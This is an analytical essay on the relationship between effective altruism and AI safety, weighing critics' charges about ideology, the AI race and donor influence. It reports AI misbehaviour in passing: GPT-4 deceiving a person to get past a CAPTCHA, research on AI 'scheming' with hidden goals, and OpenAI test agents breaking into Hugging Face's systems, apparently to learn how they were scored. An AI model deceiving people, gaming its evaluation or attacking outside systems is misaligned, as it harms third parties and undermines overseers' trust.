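The reader who asked MacAskill in 2023 what a separate AI safety movement would look like also objected to the idea. This reader had come to AI safety through effective altruist principles and thought it would be "anathema to the movement" to push such people's work outside it. Effective altruists had taken AI risk seriously before most of the world did, and the reader wanted them to embrace this as evidence for their principles and their way of building a movement. If their method helped them find one important problem early, it may help them find the next, and people deciding whether to trust the method ought to know about that early success.

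Pham explained why the movement may not get this credit. Each person who works on AI safety may do slightly better by keeping quiet about effective altruism. But if they all keep quiet, the public will hear about the movement mainly when something goes wrong, because people look for someone to blame after a scandal and rarely trace a success to its origins. The few who stay open about their affiliation then have to represent everyone else. Pham called this a prisoner's dilemma and wanted openness to become normal. The AI safety researcher Neel Nanda was open in this way in *Neel Nanda's quick takes*, where he announced that he still identified as an effective altruist, "not EA adjacent", and condemned the fraud at FTX.

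One commenter thought Pham was asking too much of ordinary members, who would be risking their careers because of what more powerful people had done. The commenter also thought "free rider" was a strange description of people who give away a tenth of their income or work for far less than they could earn elsewhere. Another argued that effective altruist ideas spread best without a brand, because a group identity gives opponents a target and makes listeners ask whether the speaker is on their side.

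The movement deserves some of the credit, but not enough to support this argument. Yudkowsky and Bostrom identified the problem first, though the movement's methods led it to choose the problem when few other donors would fund work on it. Being early is also an achievement only if the risk is real, which many critics of the movement deny. It would be circular to cite AI risk as proof of the movement's good judgement and then cite that judgement as a reason to believe in AI risk.

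Even if effective altruism deserves full credit for helping AI safety, it doesn't follow that the two should stay together. MacAskill later described people in AI safety who are grateful for the head start of about ten years they think effective altruism gave them, but who no longer need its tools for finding problems because they have already found the problem they want to work on.

### Critics from other causes

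The reader who called separation anathema shared MacAskill's fear that AI safety might take over effective altruism, but wanted to address it differently. The reader had worked with the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran intense workshops meant to make people more willing to change their minds. Many of its staff were convinced that existential risk needed to be reduced, but the reader had never seen them use the workshops to promote that view. The reader thought student groups should likewise teach people how to compare causes and let them choose. The reader found it "obviously backwards" to protect effective altruism from AI safety by moving its money and organisers to AI safety.

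In the same discussion, another commenter worried that separate conferences would reduce intellectual diversity, which Banerjee had already found lacking in student groups. People who disagreed about how much weight to give the distant future were still meeting at the same events. The commenter who suggested separate conferences expected a decent proportion of AI safety people to keep attending the general ones.

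Reardon wanted people working on different causes to meet because he thought comparison with other causes would test AI projects. He proposed that anyone who claims to be doing the most good should periodically look at the horrors of factory farming and explain why their own project matters more. He suspected that this would expose weak and speculative arguments and force people to say exactly how their work reduces existential risk. Someone who spends all their time among AI safety researchers rarely has to explain this. One reader of *The Soul of EA is in Trouble* thought he had understated the danger, because people who expect dangerous AI very soon feel they have no time to check their assumptions and so rely on experts' quick judgements. The reader argued that it isn't enough for leaders to believe in effective altruism if there is no place to "identify, research, and debate problems".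 But the reader dismissed Reardon's use of veganism as a sign of moral seriousness, calling veganism one of the least cost-effective ways to help.

A post from CEA's groups team made a more practical case for continuing general community building. It agreed that there should also be groups that talk directly about AI safety, but argued that the question of how to do the most good attracts talented people whom those groups would miss. Some organisers are also better suited to one kind of group than the other, and if all the best ones chose AI safety, effective altruism groups might disappear. Like MacAskill in 2023, the post described the movement as insurance in case AI risk turned out differently than effective altruists expect. As evidence that general groups work, it cited a 2020 survey of effective altruists and longtermists in which 42% of respondents mentioned local groups. Since these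 people had already joined, the survey can't show whether an AI safety group would have attracted them just as well.

The same post also contains the separatists' best answer. It suggested that work on the most pressing problems might go better if effective altruists were a large faction but not an overwhelming majority. They would then rely less on trusting one another and find it harder to ignore outside ideas. A coalition of people with different motives can also provide a different kind of critic. An animal welfare campaigner is well placed to ask whether AI safety deserves so much money, while a machine learning engineer with no interest in effective altruism is more likely to notice that a proposed safety method won't work. A field with its own institutions will probably attract more such engineers but lose some of the campaigners.

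### Recruits without the underlying ethics

In *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, Reardon summed up the attitude of many former effective altruists towards the movement as "thanks; we'll take it from here". He opened with a fictionalised account of a retreat held by a local group that had dropped effective altruism from its name but kept the same causes. He guessed that three or four of the roughly 25 attendees were vegetarian or vegan, where before 2023 he would have expected about 70%. When someone gave a short talk on earning to give, most of the audience nodded along and a few were mildly offended. He would once have expected hard questions about which charities work best, but now people wondered whether any worked at all. Almost everything else at the retreat was about AI.

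His second example was BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. Its most accessible reading on the risks of AI covered discrimination, copyright infringement, exploited workers and faulty self-driving cars before it reached what Reardon called "real risks". More than once, he had met people who had finished the course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about existential risk. He thought AI safety organisations were making a similar compromise by working on modest, respectable questions to gain influence they hoped to use later to prevent extinction. He admitted that this was working, since they had better staff and connections than before. But he compared them to a young idealist who enters politics, makes one compromise after another and forgets what the compromises were for. He saw 80,000 Hours' decision to concentrate on AI as perhaps the clearest sign of the trend.

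A commenter described three ways this could happen, while admitting to some caricature. The first was "never turning back the wheel", in which people keep their original aim but never feel they have enough influence to start pursuing it. They can't be sure that dangerous AI is only a couple of years away, so they go on collecting allies until it is too late.

The commenter named the second after a thought experiment about Gandhi, who accepts money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to commit murder. Each pill also makes him more willing to take the next. Similarly, someone who spends years among policymakers may come to believe that unemployment matters as much as extinction. An organisation can also change this way when it hires outsiders for their expertise, and the staff who care most about existential risk dislike the new culture and leave, which changes the culture further.

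The third way depends on status. Effective altruists respect people for being frugal, principled and serious about existential risk, so even someone who mainly wants respect will do useful work among them. In the wider world, that person would win more respect by building products or taking up whatever is in the news, and so drifts away without deciding to. The commenter guessed that this was the most common of the three, but didn't really know. Reardon thought all three were happening and reinforcing one another.

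This is a plausible account of how a field could lose its way, but there is little evidence that AI safety has done so. The retreat is partly invented, and Reardon did not say how many BlueDot graduates he had spoken to. By October 2025 BlueDot also had a course on AGI strategy that included readings on AI-enabled coups. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual task as well as a person.) Reardon wrote that there was no crisis and that most of the compromises were sensible so far. He has since started a project to revive effective altruist communities that meet in person, and has advertised for a co-founder.

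Separatists can reply that a field that needs to persuade governments and companies can't limit itself to people who share one moral philosophy. An engineer can protect an AI model from thieves without having any opinion about future generations, and a politician may vote to regulate AI companies for reasons that an effective altruist finds trivial. Learning the movement's ethics doesn't guarantee good conduct either. Bankman-Fried had known them since university, and one commenter complained that some people the movement helped to launch were now trying to speed AI up. Reardon's worry applies best to the people who run organisations, because they decide when to give up modest work for something more important. Their employees have much less need to have thought about population ethics.

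### MacAskill's essay of October 2025

MacAskill returned to the question in an essay based on a memo for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who help run the effective altruism movement. He proposed that the movement work to make the transition to a society with AGI go well. He rejected two attitudes he kept encountering. Many people deep in AI safety saw effective altruism as a "legacy movement" that could now fade away, while others wanted it to focus again on global health, animal welfare and giving.

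His list went well beyond AI safety. It included the welfare and rights of AI systems, the character that companies should give them, AI-driven persuasion, small groups using AI to seize power, and the governance of space. He suggested that 30% or more of the movement's teaching material should cover causes outside AI safety, pandemics, animal welfare and global health. He also suggested that about half of its public debate online should concern the transition to AGI, and that perhaps 15% of its people should work mainly on the newer causes at first. He argued that hardly anyone was working on these problems, and that they suited people who care about the truth and change their minds quickly. He also thought the movement had become intellectually adrift and needed new questions. But he conceded that few organisations yet existed to employ people who took his advice.

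In 2023 MacAskill had wanted AI safety to have its own movement, and by 2025 he wrote that it had become a field with its own momentum and institutions. He did not ask for it to rejoin effective altruism, but he thought the turn away from effective altruism had gone too far. In June 2022, five months before FTX failed, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy had recommended that outreach emphasise existential risk more and effective altruism less. MacAskill wrote that this may have been good advice at the time, but that the FTX collapse and the surge of interest in AI had since pushed people much further in the same direction. AI safety groups were often displacing effective altruism groups on university campuses, which he thought was probably a mistake, at least in its extent. A 20-year-old who needed three years of preparation could not start contributing to AI safety until 2028, which might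 be too late, whereas many of the newer problems would still need people then. He took seriously the reply that AI safety groups were growing fast and should make the most of it, so he wanted universities to have both kinds of group where possible.

He still valued effective altruism as a movement that keeps asking which problems matter most, and he did not want people to see it as "little more than a bootloader for the AI safety movement". In 2023 he had worried that AI was becoming the movement's only answer, but in 2025 he wanted much of the movement to think about AI, provided that it looked at many more of the problems AI might cause. He also agreed with Reardon and Pham about openness. He wrote that since FTX, leading effective altruists had adopted a "PR mentality", considering what was good for the brand before what was true, and that this had not even helped the brand. He thought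 the movement would be controversial whatever it did, so he urged experienced members to be open about their affiliation and argue for their ideas in public.

Some people already working on the newer problems were wary of his offer. One commenter, who studied how AI might gradually take power away from humans, thought effective altruists tended to see such problems in terms of individuals and consequences, and could miss what was happening to cultures and institutions. The commenter would probably turn down a chance to double the number of people in these fields if all the newcomers leaned towards consequentialism.

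## The charge that AI risk is effective altruist ideology, and whether origins discredit a claim

By the end of November 2022, critics of effective altruism were arguing that the movement's donors had created the field of AI safety, that the field had helped start a race to build powerful AI, and that people already harmed by AI had lost money and attention as a result. A new name or a separate conference could not answer this charge, because if the field rests on a mistaken idea, leaving the movement would not correct it. The charge therefore depends on whether AI risk is real, and on how much anyone can learn about that by looking at who believes in it.

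### Gebru's essay in WIRED

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020. According to Time, she lost the job after refusing to take her name off a paper that blamed the biases of large language models on a choice to put speed before safety. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). WIRED published her essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of "AI Safety"* in the same week that OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to We Count's catalogue entry, the essay argues that effective altruism has influenced the AI research agenda and created a race to develop harmful systems.

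Gebru argued that a few rich people's fears had set the priorities of a whole area of research. In her account, effective altruists had decided that preventing an AI apocalypse was the world's most pressing problem, and 80,000 Hours was steering its readers towards careers in AI safety. Billionaires who shared the worry, including Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz, funded the organisations where those readers could work.

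She then described what the money had funded. Elon Musk and the investor Peter Thiel had spoken at effective altruist conferences, and both were among the backers who pledged $1 billion when OpenAI started in 2015 with the aim of building AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI went on to make ever larger language models, and other companies followed. Some of its staff left to found Anthropic, which put more emphasis on safety and had Bankman-Fried as an investor. People who think AGI is inevitable, and will turn out either wonderful or deadly, have a reason to build a good one before anyone else builds a bad one, which can speed up the development they fear.

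Gebru argued that AI was already harming people. Language models reproduce the prejudices in the text they learn from, and companies hire badly paid workers to label data for these models. The people harmed are often poor or from minorities, and in her view little of the money went to addressing these harms because a hypothetical catastrophe took priority.

The FTX scandal matters less to this argument than its timing suggests. Bankman-Fried is one donor among several, and each step would be just as strong or weak without him, because Moskovitz, Musk and Thiel had money too. His fall made readers more willing to doubt the movement's judgement, and it showed how far a research agenda could depend on one man's fortune. But a fraud at a cryptocurrency exchange is not evidence about whether AGI is possible. The New Republic relied on the scandal much more. Its writer hoped the crash would make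 people rethink effective altruism, and went from Bankman-Fried's conduct to 80,000 Hours' list of world problems, which put AI first and climate change seventh. The collapse in November 2022 did not change the merits of that ranking.

### Torres and the TESCREAL label

Gebru developed the historical side of her argument with Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist who now considers longtermism dangerous. According to DAIR's *TESCREAL*, the two coined that acronym in 2023 for seven movements they regard as one bundle. Brennan's *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* defines the parts roughly as follows.

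| Movement | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to lengthen their lives and improve their abilities |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create new kinds of "posthuman" minds |
| Singularitarianism | Humans will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | The community around Yudkowsky, which tries to reason and decide better |
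| Effective altruism | People should use reason and evidence to do as much good as possible |
| Longtermism | Effects on the long-term future are among the most important considerations in ethics |

In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explained that they needed an acronym because the same people kept turning up in several of these movements. Bostrom, for example, helped to found longtermism, had close ties to the rationalists, and ran an institute that shared offices with CEA for years. Gebru was mainly interested in eugenics. In their joint paper, presented in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They argue that AGI developers use the language of safety to avoid accountability while their systems harm marginalised people. According to Jaiswal (2025)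 in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they also hold that money from billionaires, including Bankman-Fried, drives AGI research.

Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with links to effective altruism, grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks any delay will mean deaths that AI could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to shape the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose shared belief in elections would be obvious to a medieval peasant. But Torres, in Brennan's view, treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all, when many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism or extropianism. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because whether people worry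 more about AI or climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten extinction within 30 years, whatever they think of longtermism.

FTX has a much bigger role in Torres's later work. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, begins the case against effective altruism by saying that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried. Torres argues that MacAskill's advice to earn to give amounts to telling people they may work for immoral organisations as long as they donate enough. Torres also cites the purchase of Wytham Abbey and the promotion budget for MacAskill's book, which Torres puts at $10 million, as signs of hypocrisy. Torres raised all this in September 2026 because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Torres called the company "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the sale would bring effective altruism many billions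 of dollars.

Anthropic went public in November. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) put the proceeds at $81.3 billion. The seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Torres was therefore right that a huge sum might become available, but nobody yet knows which causes will receive it. Many employees also cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

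The description of Anthropic is more doubtful. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among the first people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, in 2010, and his sister and co-founder Daniela is married to Karnofsky, as CNN's *Why Anthropic is obsessed with existential risk* (2026) reported. But Dario told the New York Times in 2023 that he was "sympathetic" to the movement's ideas and against dividing people into tribes, and Daniela says she does not identify with the term "effective altruism". Even if Torres's description is fair, it helps predict where Anthropic's money will go, not whether its models are dangerous. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

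### Rao's criticism of the movement's reasoning

Venkatesh Rao, a blogger from outside AI ethics, has known the rationalists since about 2006 and counts many of them as friends. In *EA Safety* (2026), he describes an "EA formation" that includes effective altruism, rationalism, longtermism, AI safety and parts of the AI industry. He prefers this broad term because he cares about whose thinking the ideas have shaped. He objects to the formation's combination of very abstract, numerical moral reasoning with strong pressure to act on the results, though he doesn't regard its aims as bad.

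Rao's main distinction is between doubt within a model and doubt about the model. A forecaster who lowers an estimate from 80% to 60% has expressed doubt within a model, but may never have asked whether the model counts the right things, or whether people in another discipline or moral tradition notice something it cannot represent. Rao thinks people in the formation are practised at adjusting their numbers but bad at questioning the framework that produces them, so they look more modest than they are.

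Rao's criticism is a good reason to distrust precise probabilities of catastrophe, but it doesn't show that the true probability is low. Suppose a forecaster's model gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, and the forecaster has 50% confidence in the model. The combined estimate is 5.5% if the forecaster's best guess without the model would be 1%, and 15% if it would be 20%. Doubt about the model moves the estimate towards what the forecaster would otherwise believe, which can be higher or lower. The criticism is stronger as a case for checks on people who want to act on such numbers, because a drastic plan needs much more confidence in the model than a research grant does.

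### Whether its origin can make a belief false

The crudest version of the charge is that AI risk must be imaginary because effective altruists believe in it. Philosophers call this a genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. For example, the chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while dozing and picturing a snake with its tail in its mouth, but chemists accept the structure because of how benzene behaves.

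Some critics of effective altruism avoid the mistake of dismissing AI risk because of who believes in it. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* describes effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (which it shortens to ERL) as full of absurd ideas. The article expresses hesitation because so many people who fear AI belong to that world, but it also says "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine."

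The alternative is to examine the argument itself. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) states it in three premises. First, it is possible to build a machine far better than any human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world. Second, people could build one in the not-too-distant future. Third, unless its makers take great care, its goals may conflict with human welfare. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the AI safety side, supports the first premise by arguing that evolution, a crude process of trial and error, is unlikely to have found the best possible design for intelligence. For the third, he relies on two ideas that Bostrom helped to develop: almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence, and almost any gives an AI reasons to avoid being shut down and to acquire resources.

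None of these premises depends on longtermism. Häggström still accepts the longtermist case for AI safety but has become less keen to use it in public debate.

People can reject the premises without discussing effective altruism. In Shapira's *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards, gives reasons to be relatively unworried about extinction. One is that the ceiling on intelligence might not be very high, in which case a machine could not outthink humanity by as much as Häggström's first premise requires.

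Häggström complains that AI ethicists rarely offer objections of this kind. He quotes Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed the risk as a "ghost story", and says that when such critics do give arguments, the arguments fail. His only example is a debate he took part in, which is weak evidence about a whole field. He also speculates about why AI ethicists dismiss the risk, suggesting among other causes that politics centred on privileged and marginalised groups has trouble with a danger that would kill everyone alike. This suggestion has the same weakness as the charge against effective altruists, because explaining why people hold a view does not show that it is wrong. Häggström does at least argue for the risk first and label the psychology as speculation.

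### What the believers stand to gain

Most people cannot check Häggström's premises themselves and have to decide whom to trust, so for them it does matter who is speaking. They can reasonably apply the same caution as a judge who gives less weight to a witness paid by one side.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert with nothing to gain would warn of danger 80% of the time if the danger were real and 40% of the time if it were not. A warning from this expert is twice as likely if the danger is real, so it doubles the odds of danger. Another expert, whose salary depends on public alarm, would warn 90% of the time if the danger were real and 75% of the time if it were not, so this expert's warning multiplies the odds by only 1.2. A warning from an expert who would give it in either case leaves the odds unchanged. So a critic who shows that every expert is paid to worry has removed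 some evidence for the danger but has not produced any evidence against it.

The owners of AI companies have large financial reasons both to warn about AI and to play down its risks. NPR reported that each of Anthropic's co-founders holds a stake worth more than $20 billion, and that the company warned in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks" from advanced AI. Critics regard such warnings as advertising. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025, describes "safety-washing", in which executives warn that AI could be catastrophic and then present themselves as the good people who must build it before the bad ones do. But the same shareholders would lose a fortune if governments took the warnings seriously and stopped the companies from building it. Companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. Because these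 motives conflict, an AI executive's warning deserves little weight by itself.

Warnings from people who leave AI companies are harder to attribute to financial motives. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Some right-wing commentators nevertheless suspected an organised campaign, and DataRepublican traced the funding to effective altruism in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*.

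The critics have interests too. Gebru runs an institute whose subject competes with AI safety for attention, and Torres asks readers of the September essay to buy subscriptions. By the same reasoning, *Transformer*'s criticism of AI safety's insularity deserves extra weight, because most of its funding comes from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor.

### Why independence matters

An honest group with no financial interests can still give a false impression of how much evidence there is if its members all got their belief from the same place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the odds of some danger are 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%, and that one person's statement that it is real would double those odds. If ten people say it is real and each reached that belief independently, the odds rise to about even. If all ten are repeating the same source, their statements together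 count as one, and the probability rises only to about 0.2%.

| How the ten witnesses formed their views | Odds multiplied by | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each judged independently from separate evidence | 2 × 2 × … (ten times) = 1,024 | About 51% |
| Two groups, each repeating its own source | 2 × 2 = 4 | About 0.4% |
| All ten repeated one source | 2 | About 0.2% |

Real people usually fall in between. Ten researchers may all have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, but each could have found a mistake in it, so their agreement is stronger evidence than one reader's. If the first doubles the odds and each of the other nine multiplies them by only 1.1, together they multiply the odds by about 4.7. That is more than double the effect of a single witness, but far less than the factor of 1,024 from ten independent witnesses who each double the odds.

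Much of the AI safety field looks like this intermediate case, since it has few donors and a close-knit membership. *Transformer* describes researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area who work, live and go out with one another. Many publish on LessWrong, a rationalist forum. To join its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, they must win the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues. A common answer was that they already worked with everybody they wanted to talk to.

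*Transformer* also quotes a warning from researchers who examined studies of "scheming", in which an AI system pursues hidden goals. They noted that most papers reporting such behaviour came from a small, overlapping set of authors in one tight-knit community. They compared this group with the scientists who, 50 years earlier, had wanted to find language in apes and read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers took the risks seriously and wanted better evidence for them. In April 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* added that AI safety had traditionally excluded the public "by design", which kept out more people who might have disagreed.

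There is also a selection effect, because people who find the argument for AI risk convincing are more likely to join the field, and people who don't are more likely to leave or never apply. A survey of AI safety researchers would therefore find high levels of concern whether or not the argument was sound. This was part of MacAskill's doubts in 2023 about how far his own circle had shaped his views.

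The discount also applies to critics. Many articles that describe AI safety as TESCREAL ideology rely on the same paper by Gebru and Torres, so they don't count as separate findings about the history of AI.

### Evidence from outside the movement

The best-known people outside effective altruism who warn about AI risk are Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he no longer thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. Bengio turned to the subject after seeing what ChatGPT could do. Both signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Neither owed his career to effective altruist donors, and both changed their minds after watching the technology improve, so their concern did not come from the movement.

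Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are not entirely separate from effective altruism. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had published similar arguments years earlier, and LawZero, the research organisation that Bengio launched in 2025, received early money from Open Philanthropy, among others. If Hinton's and Bengio's expertise counts, so does that of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them. He argues that the fear is unfounded, and he debated Bengio on the question in June 2023. Hinton and Bengio show that an expert can take AI risk seriously without belonging to the movement, but experts do not agree about the risk.

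*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of a broader sample, 2,778 AI researchers. The median respondent put the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or to something similarly permanent and severe, at 5%. Most respondents had no connection with effective altruism, though the survey's organisers, AI Impacts, came out of the rationalist community and chose the questions. Only about 15% of the researchers contacted replied, and those who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer. Machine learning researchers also have no proven skill at predicting extinction. The survey is still strong evidence against the idea that only effective altruists take the risk seriously.

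Recorded behaviour is better evidence than any of these opinions because other people can examine it. In 2024 Häggström could cite only isolated and fairly harmless cases, such as GPT-4 deceiving someone to get past a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep machines out of websites. The record is now more serious. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had likely carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Hugging Face had noticed the attack without help from AI safety researchers, and OpenAI had commercial reasons to wish it had not happened.

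Part of the explanation does come from METR, which effective altruists helped to establish. METR investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined it, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. A reader who distrusts METR can discount this account of the agents' motives and still accept that they broke in. The incident makes it more credible that AI systems will do damage their developers never asked for. It is much weaker evidence that such systems could or would kill everyone, which also depends on how capable they become and how well people can stop them.

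The press sometimes confuses independence from a company with independence from the movement. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, called METR an independent evaluator when reporting its finding that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR is not part of Anthropic, but *Transformer* notes that it has hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours, and that several of its researchers came from the leading AI companies. METR's measurements can still be sound, but it should not be counted as a source wholly separate from the movement.

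### Whether the movement started the AI race

The best evidence for Gebru's claim about the race is the careers of a few people. Amodei had taken the Giving What We Can pledge a decade before he helped lead OpenAI's work on GPT-3, which Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) calls the seed of ChatGPT. He and six other former OpenAI employees then founded Anthropic. They believed leading on safety required building advanced models as well as studying them. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described the company's position as a paradox. Whatever their intentions, the founders had added a major competitor to the race, which investors valued at more than $1 trillion by November 2026.

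Some people who fear AI agree with this criticism. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, attacked Yudkowsky's record in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*. She said he had originally wanted his own institute to build a powerful AI, and had never considered whether it was right to attempt this without asking the rest of humanity. Altman claimed in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest opponents, but his claim fits what Elmore and Gebru say. It implicates the rationalists more than effective altruism, though, because DeepMind began in 2010, before effective altruism had a name.

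It is harder to say whether there would have been a race anyway. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it for the first GPT a year later. *Transformer* points out that training such a model then took only a handful of specialised chips, so a university laboratory could have done it. Once the models were useful, companies with no interest in effective altruism had plenty of commercial reasons to build larger ones. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from its share sale, about 400 times the $205 million that Coefficient Giving spent on AI groups between January 2024 and late 2025.

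Early money and recruits can matter far more than their size suggests, so this comparison does not clear the movement of responsibility for the race. Most plausibly, people worried about AI brought the race forward, perhaps by some years, and commercial competition has driven it since. Nobody can measure how many years, because we can't observe what would have happened without them. AI safety researchers also did little to slow the race at first. Häggström recalls that proposing a slowdown was almost taboo among them until about 2022, because they feared sounding like Luddites.

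If Gebru is right about the race, that is a serious criticism of effective altruists' judgement, but it is not a reason to be less afraid of AI. Casper's position shows how such criticism and fear of AI can go together. He supports a pause in AI development and also wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals, because he worries about a handful of companies holding that much power.

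### Whether AI risk takes attention from present harms

Gebru also argues that worry about extinction takes resources from people whom AI harms today. Häggström notes that this assumes a fixed supply of attention. If newspapers print a set number of articles about AI each year, every one about extinction replaces one about another AI topic. But alarm about extinction could make editors print more articles about AI, including some about discrimination. He thinks only evidence can settle which effect is stronger, and in 2024 he found two preliminary studies on the question.

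Grunewald tracked several measures of interest in AI ethics through 2023, when warnings about extinction were widely reported. Attention and resources for AI ethics appear to have grown substantially that year. The release of GPT-4 alone might have produced this growth, so the study cannot show that the warnings helped, but it does make it less likely that they drew much attention or many resources away from AI ethics. Friedrich found in an experiment that people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of action on the problems that AI ethicists study.

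Both studies concern public attention after Gebru's essay appeared, but her complaint was mainly about research money and corporate priorities over many years. That complaint has some support. According to the Social Science Research Council's *AI safety on whose terms?*, when Lazar and Nelson criticised the technical AI safety agenda in *Science* in July 2023, they observed that AI companies were investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from existing systems. The companies might have made those cuts anyway to save money. It is therefore still unclear whether work on AI risk takes money from work on present harms, and both sides often speak with more confidence than the evidence supports.

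Häggström also found the hostility less mutual than he had expected. He found that AI ethicists often asked AI safety people to be quiet, but that AI safety people rarely asked the same of them. He quotes Hinton, who considered superhuman AI a greater threat than bias and discrimination but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of cutting that qualification when they quoted Hinton.

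Häggström wants AI ethics and AI safety to form an alliance against people who oppose any restraint on AI. He argues that companies that cannot stop a chatbot from producing racist text will not be able to control something much more powerful. Torres rejects the alliance, arguing that many AI safety people would join the race to superintelligence as soon as they thought they could control it. Häggström once found that idea absurd, but he now concedes that the conduct of the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gives it some support, because all three signed the statement on extinction risk and kept racing.

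## The charge that effective altruist donors gained hidden influence over policy and companies

Someone convinced that AI could kill everyone might still object to one foundation paying the people who help write AI laws, because voters can't remove a donor from office and lawmakers can't judge advice properly unless they know who paid for it. In 2023 critics made versions of this complaint in an investor's essay, in a news investigation and after a fight over who should run OpenAI. The charge of "hidden influence" combines two claims, that donors had influence and that they concealed it, and a critic can be right about only one of them.

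### Andreessen's Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. In June 2023 the firm's website published his 7,000-word essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He said he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023).

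Andreessen borrowed an idea that economists use to explain Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited because it closed down their legal competitors. In the AI version, as SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, the Baptists spread a moral panic and the bootleggers take advantage of it. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the banking reform of 2010, which was supposed to deal with "too big to fail" banks but, he says, left the same banks much larger. He expected AI regulation to protect the biggest AI companies from competition in the same way.

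He also argued that anyone who receives a salary or grant to promote fear of AI is probably a bootlegger. He applied this to both AI safety researchers and AI ethicists, so his suspicion would cover Gebru as well as the movement she criticizes.

Andreessen accepted that attacking people's motives is not enough, and he gave reasons for thinking that believers in AI risk were wrong. He argued that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more develop a wish to kill anyone than a toaster will. He also complained that they had no testable hypothesis. He suggested that some exaggerated the danger to make their own work sound important, and that others were paid to worry. He said that AI risk had become a cult, and compared it to religious movements that expect the world to end and a purified one to replace it. He said its wealthy donors included, "until recently,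 Sam Bankman-Fried".

That is the essay's only mention of Bankman-Fried. Andreessen uses him as an example of the kind of person the cult attracted, but never names effective altruism or FTX and doesn't say what Bankman-Fried's money bought.

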